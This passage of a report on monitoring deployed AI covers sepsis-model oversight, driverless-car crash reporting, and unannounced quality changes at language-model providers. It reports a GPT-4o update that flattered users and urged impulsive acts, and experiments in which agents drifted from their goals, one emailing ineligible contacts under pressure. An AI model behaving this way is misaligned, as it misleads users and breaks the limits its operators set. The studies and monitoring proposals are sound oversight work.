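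Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. Counting those patients as misses lowers the share of Michigan's cases that the model caught from 60% to about 42%.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis used to judge the alert. The researchers thought this effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels. They did not test whether the model reduced deaths.

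By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan test and almost three years after Epic released the better version.

### Clearance and changes approved in advance

Epic introduced its model without clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Many other medical AI products do need FDA authorisation, and more than 1,600 have it, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). Most came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The manufacturer does not have to test the device prospectively on patients.

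A manufacturer that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. Under a 2022 law, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer expects to make, explains how it will test them and assesses their risks. Changes that stay within the plan need no further application.

For example, a company whose software finds collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It could promise to release an update only if the software still finds at least 95% of the collapsed lungs in a fixed set of test images. Medicine therefore has something close to the change control that US bank regulators dropped from their guidance in April 2026. But such a plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes on purpose, not changes in hospitals' patients like the one in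 March 2020.

### What the adverse-event reports contain

After clearing a device, the FDA relies heavily on adverse-event reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They usually have 30 days. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions, even though they are often the first to see them.

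*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 cleared AI devices with the FDA's database and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood-glucose meter, accounted for 594 (63%) of them. The paper also attributes over 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, which does not fit its own table. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and the manufacturers of these two products may have been more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that the products were unusually bad.

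Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

Without a date or a place, a regulator can't tell whether problems began after an update or are limited to one kind of hospital. The categories were also unreliable. Two reports recorded deaths, but the details of neither suggested that the device was responsible. In another case, a patient's heart scan was wrongly read as clear, and the manufacturer traced the mistake to an analyst, not the software.

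### Why gradual decline goes unreported

An adverse-event report describes one event, which suits a pump that stops or a hip implant that breaks. A model that predicts probabilities is wrong about some patients even when it works as intended. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of a disease at 80%. If the patient is healthy, nobody can tell from this case alone whether the device malfunctioned. But if the device gives a hundred patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, something is clearly wrong.

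The same problem would arise if a sepsis model slowly got worse. Suppose it normally catches 60% of cases and drift reduces this to 50%. By the sample-size formula used earlier, with the same error rates, a hospital would need to check about 151 sepsis cases to detect the change. The model would miss about 60 of those cases before the drift and about 75 after it. The 15 extra misses would look like the other 60, so no doctor would have a particular reason to file a report.

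A hospital that counted outcomes could detect this decline quite quickly. Michigan had 1,345 eligible sepsis cases in four months of the 2026 study, so it would see the 151 cases needed in about two weeks. A small hospital with one case a day would need five months and would do better to pool its figures with other hospitals.

Doctors may also stop using a tool that has become unhelpful. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody then has a reason to report it, so the worst tools could produce very few reports. They propose that manufacturers update the FDA every quarter on a device's performance and on any significant changes in its training data or in how hospitals use it. The American Hospital Association has also asked the agency to adapt its reports to problems such as shifting performance, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

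### What recalls reveal

Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum, 2025). Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, had been recalled. These devices accounted for 182 recall events, since the researchers counted each combination of device and recall number separately. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error, with 109 events.

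Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared through 510(k). About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year, and roughly another 1.5% in each of the next two. Problems that appear this early were probably present at launch, so they look more like Epic's weak first version than like drift. Recalls may also be a poor measure of drift, because manufacturers can correct a model with an ordinary software update, and the study did not include those updates.

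Devices without a reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. After they adjusted for other differences, the link was weaker and quite uncertain.

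Among the recalled devices, the most frequently reported problem was that people did not use them as the manufacturer expected. A manufacturer that monitors its software only by retesting it would not learn that a hospital was using it for the wrong patients.

### The FDA's search for something better

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked hospitals, manufacturers and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in use. It asked what they measure, over what period, what triggers a closer look and how they divide the work between experts and automatic checks. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. The agency stressed that the document was not guidance and did not propose a change in policy.

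The answers do not appear to have led directly to any guidance on measuring performance in use. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It contains 26 questions, some about monitoring and AI agents. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the discussion paper is not guidance either. According to the law firm Katten (2026), one idea is that a manufacturer may have to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as its own product. This would help when an AI provider makes updates without the hospital hearing about them.

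The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's plan for the year to September 2027 includes draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of its January 2025 draft on managing AI devices throughout their life.

The most practical step so far is a contract with ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI (2026) announced it on 3 December. It is still recruiting hospitals and will continue until March 2027, according to Yesil. In August, ECRI had already extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI errors. That network will probably have some of the same gaps as the FDA's database, but the new project could detect declines in performance that no individual doctor would notice.

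### What monitoring in a hospital looks like

The four health systems in the 2026 sepsis study did much of what permanent monitoring would require. Their software scored patients every 15 minutes, and the researchers later compared the scores with sepsis cases identified automatically from patient records. They measured discrimination, false alerts, how early warnings came, and differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found the large differences between thresholds and the gap in the first hour. They found no group for which the model did clearly better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would suggest.

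The evaluation was done once and covered two to 17 months, depending on the health system, so it would not have detected a decline that began later. The paper gives no cost, but repeating the calculation every month should be fairly cheap once a hospital has written the code, because nobody has to read each patient's file.

Responding to the alerts probably takes much more work. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours of an alert, or about two to three hours of work at five minutes an alert. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the work but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

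Running an old model silently beside the new one, as these hospitals did, is particularly useful for finding out why performance has dropped. If both models get worse at the same time, the patients or the records have probably changed, while a drop in the new model alone is more likely to come from its settings or training.

### Who is responsible when control is shared?

Epic chose the sepsis model's inputs and trained it. Each hospital set the alert threshold, chose who received the alerts, and was able to switch them off. The doctor or nurse decided what to do for the patient. In contrast to the trading and banking cases, none of the studies of the model mentions a penalty for Epic, the hospitals or the clinicians.

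If a patient were harmed, US courts would generally judge the doctor by what a competent colleague would have done, whatever the software recommended. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and may be liable for its own if it keeps using a tool it knows is faulty. Claims against the vendor are often harder to win, partly because the vendor can argue that a clinician made the final decision and because courts have not always treated software as a product.

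This gives a lot of responsibility to the person with the least information. A doctor can reasonably answer for ignoring an alert about a patient who was obviously ill, but can't know that the model misses two-thirds of cases unless someone has measured it. The hospital is best placed to measure this because it has the outcomes and controls the threshold. The vendor should answer for its updates and the accuracy figures it publishes. It may also be the only party able to compare many hospitals, which helps because a rise in alerts at 24 hospitals at once is much easier to interpret than a rise at one.

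Requiring a clinician to look at every result does not ensure adequate oversight. Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, gives the example of a doctor who glances at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. The hospital cannot learn from that glance how often its doctors catch serious errors, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). Schabacker wants hospitals to decide before they introduce a tool who has the authority to intervene, including by overriding a single result, suspending the tool across a unit or deciding when it is safe to use again.

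The decision to restart a paused tool is the easiest to neglect. Michigan could pause its alerts based on the nurses' complaints, but complaints can't guide the restart because they stop when the alerts do. That decision requires recent figures on the tool's accuracy, so the hospital should keep calculating scores in the background during the pause.

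## Driverless cars: compulsory crash reports and the Cruise case

Companies that run driverless cars in the US have five days to report a crash, whereas makers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report an injury. The five-day deadline comes from an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the vehicle safety regulator, first issued in 2021. Because the order covers crashes, it applied when a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, but not when cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, began passing stopped school buses two years later, since the cars hit nobody.

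### Who must report which crashes

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists the manufacturers and operators that must report crashes. It distinguishes automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, from Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully attentive. A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended.

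| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 (or less in some cases, such as hitting another vehicle) | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

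The deadline runs from the day the company hears about the crash, even if only through an unverified news story or customer complaint. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January, according to NHTSA (2026). Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

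The 2025 amendment relaxed the rules from 16 June that year. Companies previously had one day to make a first report on the most serious crashes. NHTSA also introduced the $1,000 threshold, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information, and stopped requiring updates that contained nothing new. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* mentions earlier speculation that the agency would repeal the order altogether. The order instead runs until April 2028.

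Finance does not appear to have an equivalent duty for AI agents. US banks must tell their regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred, but a payment-disputes agent wrongly approving refunds would not normally count as one. A bank could therefore find and correct such a fault without other banks or the public hearing about it.

### What the crash data can't show

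Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how many miles those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 10 million miles and another reports 10 in one million. The second company's crash rate is two and a half times as high, but the published data would show only that it had a quarter as many crashes. The missing fleet and mileage figures also make drift hard for outsiders to detect, since a doubling of crashes may only reflect a doubling of the fleet.

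Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that driverless cars tend to record and transmit a lot of data, while the maker of a driver-assistance system may learn of a crash only if the owner reports it. If one maker learns of 90% of its crashes and another of 30%, the second will look three times as safe even if their actual crash rates are the same.

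Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the written account of the crash. An outsider would most want these items to trace a fault to an update. The agency also publishes only the month of each crash, and some crashes appear more than once. The data are good for finding individual crashes to investigate but a poor basis for ranking companies.

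### Cruise on 2 October 2023

That evening a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car could not have predicted this, according to a technical analysis described in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car detected the first collision but slowed only slightly before hitting her too.

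The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, which is often sensible after a minor collision. Fortune (2024) reports that the woman was trapped underneath and the car dragged her 20 feet, severely injuring her.

The car reached about 7 mph while dragging her. If it accelerated steadily from a standstill, the movement lasted about four seconds, which is hardly long enough for a remote worker to understand the scene and intervene. The car contacted remote staff and sent them a three-second, low-resolution clip that showed the collision but not the dragging. A 14-second clip that followed a few minutes later didn't show the dragging either.

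More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before a meeting with the San Francisco mayor's office on 3 October, according to The Verge Today. In that day's briefings for officials, Cruise played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging. Internet problems probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing the whole video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

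This account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate. According to Cruise, the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. Fortune reports that the firm found the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators, but that it blamed "poor leadership" and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that the firm's report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions.

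Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA under the general order also left out the dragging. A bad internet connection can't explain that omission. Smith notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its later 30-day report. A longer deadline would not have prevented the omission, because Cruise already had the information when it wrote the first report.

### What the penalties were for

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The department had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, also suspended Cruise's permit.

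| Date | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits | Driving and disclosure |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars | How the cars responded after a crash |
| June 2024 | $112,500 penalty from the Public Utilities Commission | Disclosure |
| September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors | A false report to NHTSA |

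All three fines, about $2.1 million in total, were for what Cruise told the authorities or failed to tell them. The driving fault led to the recall and contributed to the suspensions. The fines were small for a company of this size, and losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise cut 24% of its workforce and dismissed nine executives, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Prosecutors charged the company but no individuals.

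NHTSA's consent order also required Cruise to report its mileage, the number of vehicles it ran and relevant software changes. The agency evidently considered this information useful for supervising a company, although the general order doesn't require it.

The recall addressed a fault too rare to detect by monitoring crash rates. Cruise estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To find such a fault, someone has to think of the situation beforehand, in this case a person under the car after a collision, and test how the software responds.

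### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company changed how its software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A change elsewhere in the software had made an existing function dangerous, as happened with Knight Capital's old trading code.

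| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the new software, which reaches most cars in mid-September |
| 22 September | First case that Waymo later attributes to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
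| 23 January 2026 | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, opens its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a new investigation into whether the fix worked |

Waymo and outsiders both detected the pattern. The company's monitoring recorded the case on 22 September, and in October its engineers traced the fault while investigating a rise in such events. The Atlanta incident also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review its bus footage, which showed a series of violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Waymo's account does not give the exact date when its engineers found the cause, so it is unclear whether they did so before NHTSA stepped in.

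Austin's cases began in the first week of classes in August, weeks before most cars had the new software, so some of them may have had another cause.

The number of violations after the fix is not public. Austin's school district reported 19 cases in a letter to NHTSA, including five after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the update (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software. By late January the district had counted 23 cases and said they had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

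NHTSA has since found that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the original fault, all from before 17 November. If NHTSA's count includes those 12, at least 13 incidents must have happened after the update.

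The fix may have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it. Suppose Waymo's cars passed two stopped school buses a week in the 13 weeks before 17 November, and the fix halved that rate. There would be 26 violations before the fix and 35 over the roughly 35 school weeks in the following year. To judge the fix, NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus. It asked Waymo for that figure in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

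Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company refused, saying that its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo also says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records and reports it.

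The recall established one cause and one remedy. NHTSA's new investigation of 2,895 vehicles will examine why violations continued. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Neither Waymo nor the investigators have reported a collision in any of these school bus cases.

### Help when the car asks for it

At least one later violation had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five human drivers also passed the bus. Waymo's November fix would not have prevented this violation, because it addressed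 a fault in which the software wrongly determined that the car was blocking the bus.

Waymo calls this arrangement remote assistance. The car contacts a worker, who gives information or advice while the software keeps driving. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that in rare cases some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 mph, but that Waymo told a senator this had never happened outside training. Tesla's staff sometimes drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph, according to TechYes.

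Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 of its remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time. It has some 3,000 cars, or about 43 per agent, which is far too many for the agents to watch each one continuously. An agent is in the loop when a car requests help, but nobody is on the loop, monitoring the car, for the rest of the trip, so the software in effect decides when a human reviews its driving.

Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies in February 2026, and they refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Staffing sets a rough upper limit on the rate. If an average request takes one minute, 70 agents can answer at most 4,200 an hour, or 1.4 per car with the whole fleet on the road.

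This kind of oversight fails if the car doesn't detect that it needs help. Cruise's car had interpreted the crash incorrectly and moved without waiting for advice. Suppose a fleet would wrongly pass 100 buses without assistance, and the cars ask for help in 80 of those cases. If the human agents answer 95% of the questions correctly, 24 violations remain, 20 because the car never asked and four because the agent was wrong. Perfect agents would reduce the total only to 20. If agents were still 95% accurate but the cars asked for help in 95 cases, the total would fall to about 10.

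Remote assistants can also introduce mistakes, as in Austin, where the car had already stopped. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office (2026) says the Austin case casts doubt on this. The safety researcher Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together. That is a better test than whether the staff count as drivers, but outsiders can't apply it without knowing how often the cars ask for help and how often the answers are wrong.

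## Language-model agents: measured drift and unannounced changes by providers

Waymo knew when it had changed its cars' software, and its engineers could read the code once the cars began passing school buses. A bank that builds an agent on a rented language model usually has neither advantage. The provider may change the model, the servers that run it or the instructions given to it, and the bank may notice only that its agent has started behaving oddly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published fairly frank accounts of changes that made their services worse, and these accounts give some idea of how long even a provider takes to notice.

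### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A payment-disputes agent with the same tendency might accept every customer's claim and issue too many refunds.

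OpenAI staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days, and the whole episode lasted about five. OpenAI does not report the new version's share of traffic, but the release was complete by Friday, so the new version presumably handled nearly all GPT-4o conversations in ChatGPT that weekend.

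OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please raters would naturally do well in the A/B test, which relied partly on the same kind of rating.

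Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. These testers apparently lacked the influence that bank validators were supposed to have under the old US guidance. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to announce subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

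### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's faults in 2025 lasted much longer. Its Claude models run on several kinds of chip and reach customers directly or through Amazon and Google. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the faults to three bugs in the systems that serve the models.

From 5 August, some requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model, at first 0.8%, went to servers set up for much longer texts and got worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes caused a model to discard the most likely next word.

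Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The company deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September.

Anthropic's tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer may still be right. The company also admits relying too heavily on noisy tests. Its privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

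A fault that affects 0.8% of requests is also hard to measure. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of test cases and a misrouted request fails half the time. The fault then raises the overall failure rate from 10% to 10.3%, and by the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting that increase takes about 55,000 test cases. Once the share of misrouted requests had risen to 16%, the failure rate under the same assumptions would be 16.4%, and about 160 cases would be enough.

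The harm also fell unevenly, which averages don't show. Once a user's request had reached a wrong server, later requests in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message misrouted. An agent may make dozens of requests in a single task, so misrouting a small share of requests can affect a large share of users.

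On 12 September Anthropic announced that it had identified the causes, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It published the full explanation five days later, 43 days after the first bug. By then, a bank with the 30-day log limit from the earlier example would have lost about the first two weeks of logs from the incident.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The closest comparable account from 2026, also from Anthropic, concerns changes to Claude Code itself. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the changes did not affect customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (the API). They would therefore have affected a bank that had bought Claude Code, but not one that had built its own agent on the API.

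On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the agent did before answering, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. In its tests, the lower setting had produced much faster answers and only slightly worse results. Anthropic announced the change inside the product, and users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent. The company added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most users kept the new default, and it restored the old one on 7 April.

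On 26 March the provider introduced a change meant to save money when someone resumed a session after more than an hour. The program should have cleared the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent therefore continued without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

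That bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction telling the agent to keep its text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no problem. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and performance fell by 3% on one of them. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

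| Change | Started | Share of traffic | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Not given | 28–29 April | 4–5 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at worst | 4–16 September, later on Amazon | 30–42 |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 25 August 2025 | Not given | 2 September | 8 |
| Likely words discarded | 25–26 August 2025 | Not given | 4 September for one model, 12 September for another | 9–18 |
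| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March 2026 | Not given | 7 April | 34 |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | Not given | 10 April | 15 |
| Shorter answers in Claude Code | 16 April 2026 | Not given | 20 April | 4 |

The day counts in the table run until each fault was repaired, so they are upper limits on the detection delay. Anthropic does not give the exact day it recognised each fault.

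User complaints played a large part in all these cases, but they can mislead. When OpenAI investigated reports that its programming agent Codex was getting worse, it found some smaller faults and shifts in behaviour, but no single large problem that would explain a steady decline (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). A fault that nobody complains about may never lead to a published account, so these cases probably make users look better at detecting faults than they are.

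Official notices can be of little help at first. On 27 October 2026 OpenAI reported "degraded performance" in its 6.1 Sol model for API customers. The first notice, *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), gave no cause and did not specify whether answers had become worse or only slower. A bank reading it would know to check its agent without knowing which problem to check for.

### Identical requests, different answers

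Providers struggled to detect these faults partly because a language model's output varies even without a fault. The same request can produce different answers a minute apart, an agent can stray from its task over an afternoon, and the service can change over several weeks. A bank that mistakes ordinary variation between answers for a change in the service will keep raising false alarms with its provider.

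Khatchadourian and Franco measured the variation between identical requests. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, gave five models three financial tasks: answering questions from the annual filings of three US banks, writing database queries, and drafting short client messages. They ran each task 16 times per model at two "temperatures", a setting for how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, making 480 runs in all. An answer counted as consistent only if it was identical to the others, character for character. At a temperature of zero, which should remove the deliberate randomness, the results were:

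| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Client messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, consistency on the filings fell to 88% for Granite and 56% for Qwen, but both models still wrote identical database queries every time. A fixed task format seems to limit how much the output can vary.

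Khatchadourian and Franco go too far in concluding that smaller models suit regulated work better. They tested only one model with 120 billion parameters, so its result may be due to how it was built or served rather than its size. Both researchers work at IBM, which makes the Granite model that scored 100%. Sixteen identical answers are also compatible with a true consistency as low as 81%. They acknowledge that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

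The basic finding is still useful because it shows that setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same answer. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, in which a large model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. The answers varied because servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the calculation. The answer a bank receives may therefore depend on how busy the provider is with other customers' requests.

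### Drift during a single task

An agent can also move away from its instructions while it works. In 2025 Rauno Arike and colleagues tested this with a simulated trading agent that had to choose between two incompatible goals. They counted drift both when the agent acted for the wrong goal and when it failed to act for the right one. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) reports that firmly telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal significantly reduced drift in every model.

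A 2026 follow-up by Achyutha Menon and colleagues found that newer models resisted the standard pressure but tended to drift when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Voroshilov describes both experiments as somewhat artificial, since real agents rarely face two openly opposed goals. But drift passed on from an earlier agent could easily occur in a bank that upgrades its model halfway through a long case, because the better model starts with the old one's mistakes in its history.

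Voroshilov's own experiment used more ordinary pressure. He invented a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 contacts, and gave an agent the job of emailing quarterly results. The agent could lawfully email only current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing, 14 people in the main version of the data. A simulated manager then sent six increasingly impatient messages asking for more recipients, none of which told the agent to ignore a rule.

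In half the runs, the agent's instructions listed the three conditions. In the other half, they described its job only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting, which is how Voroshilov thinks many small firms would describe it.

| Instructions | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it emailed ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions listed | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
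| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as that between four and 13 in only about one in 400 such experiments. (Voroshilov's abstract gives two runs instead of four, but that seems to be the result for a shorter series of three messages.) In the worst run, the agent wrote to 220 people, of whom at least 206 were ineligible and 131 had no demonstrable consent. The abstract puts the share without consent at 94%, but by these counts it is 60%.

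The mistake was in who received the emails. Each email was correct and well written, so reading them would not have revealed it. A reviewer would have had to compare the recipients with the firm's conditions or look at the agent's searches.

Voroshilov then added four controls to the version with vague instructions: a statement of the agent's purpose at every turn, a search tool that returned only eligible contacts, a log, and a check before each email. With all four, the agent emailed no ineligible people in 15 runs. With only the log and the check, it searched too widely in every run and tried to send 2 to 12 forbidden emails per run, and the check stopped them all. In two of these runs, not even the eligible clients received an email.

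Voroshilov's results don't support his claim that each control is sufficient alone. A log changes nothing by itself, and four of 15 runs were still bad when the instructions listed the conditions. The evidence is better for the restricted search tool and the final check, since both block the forbidden action. The experiment used one invented firm and one main model, with only two incomplete runs on a second. Voroshilov scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

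### Rerunning a fixed test set

The most obvious way to detect a change over weeks is to give the agent the same work again. A bank that uses an agent to route complaints could take 500 past complaints, have experienced staff decide which department should handle each, and freeze the agent's instructions, documents and settings. It would run the set several times at launch to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed. Then it would rerun the set every day or week, and after any notice from the provider. Since the complaints stay the same, a worse result can't come from a change in what customers send.

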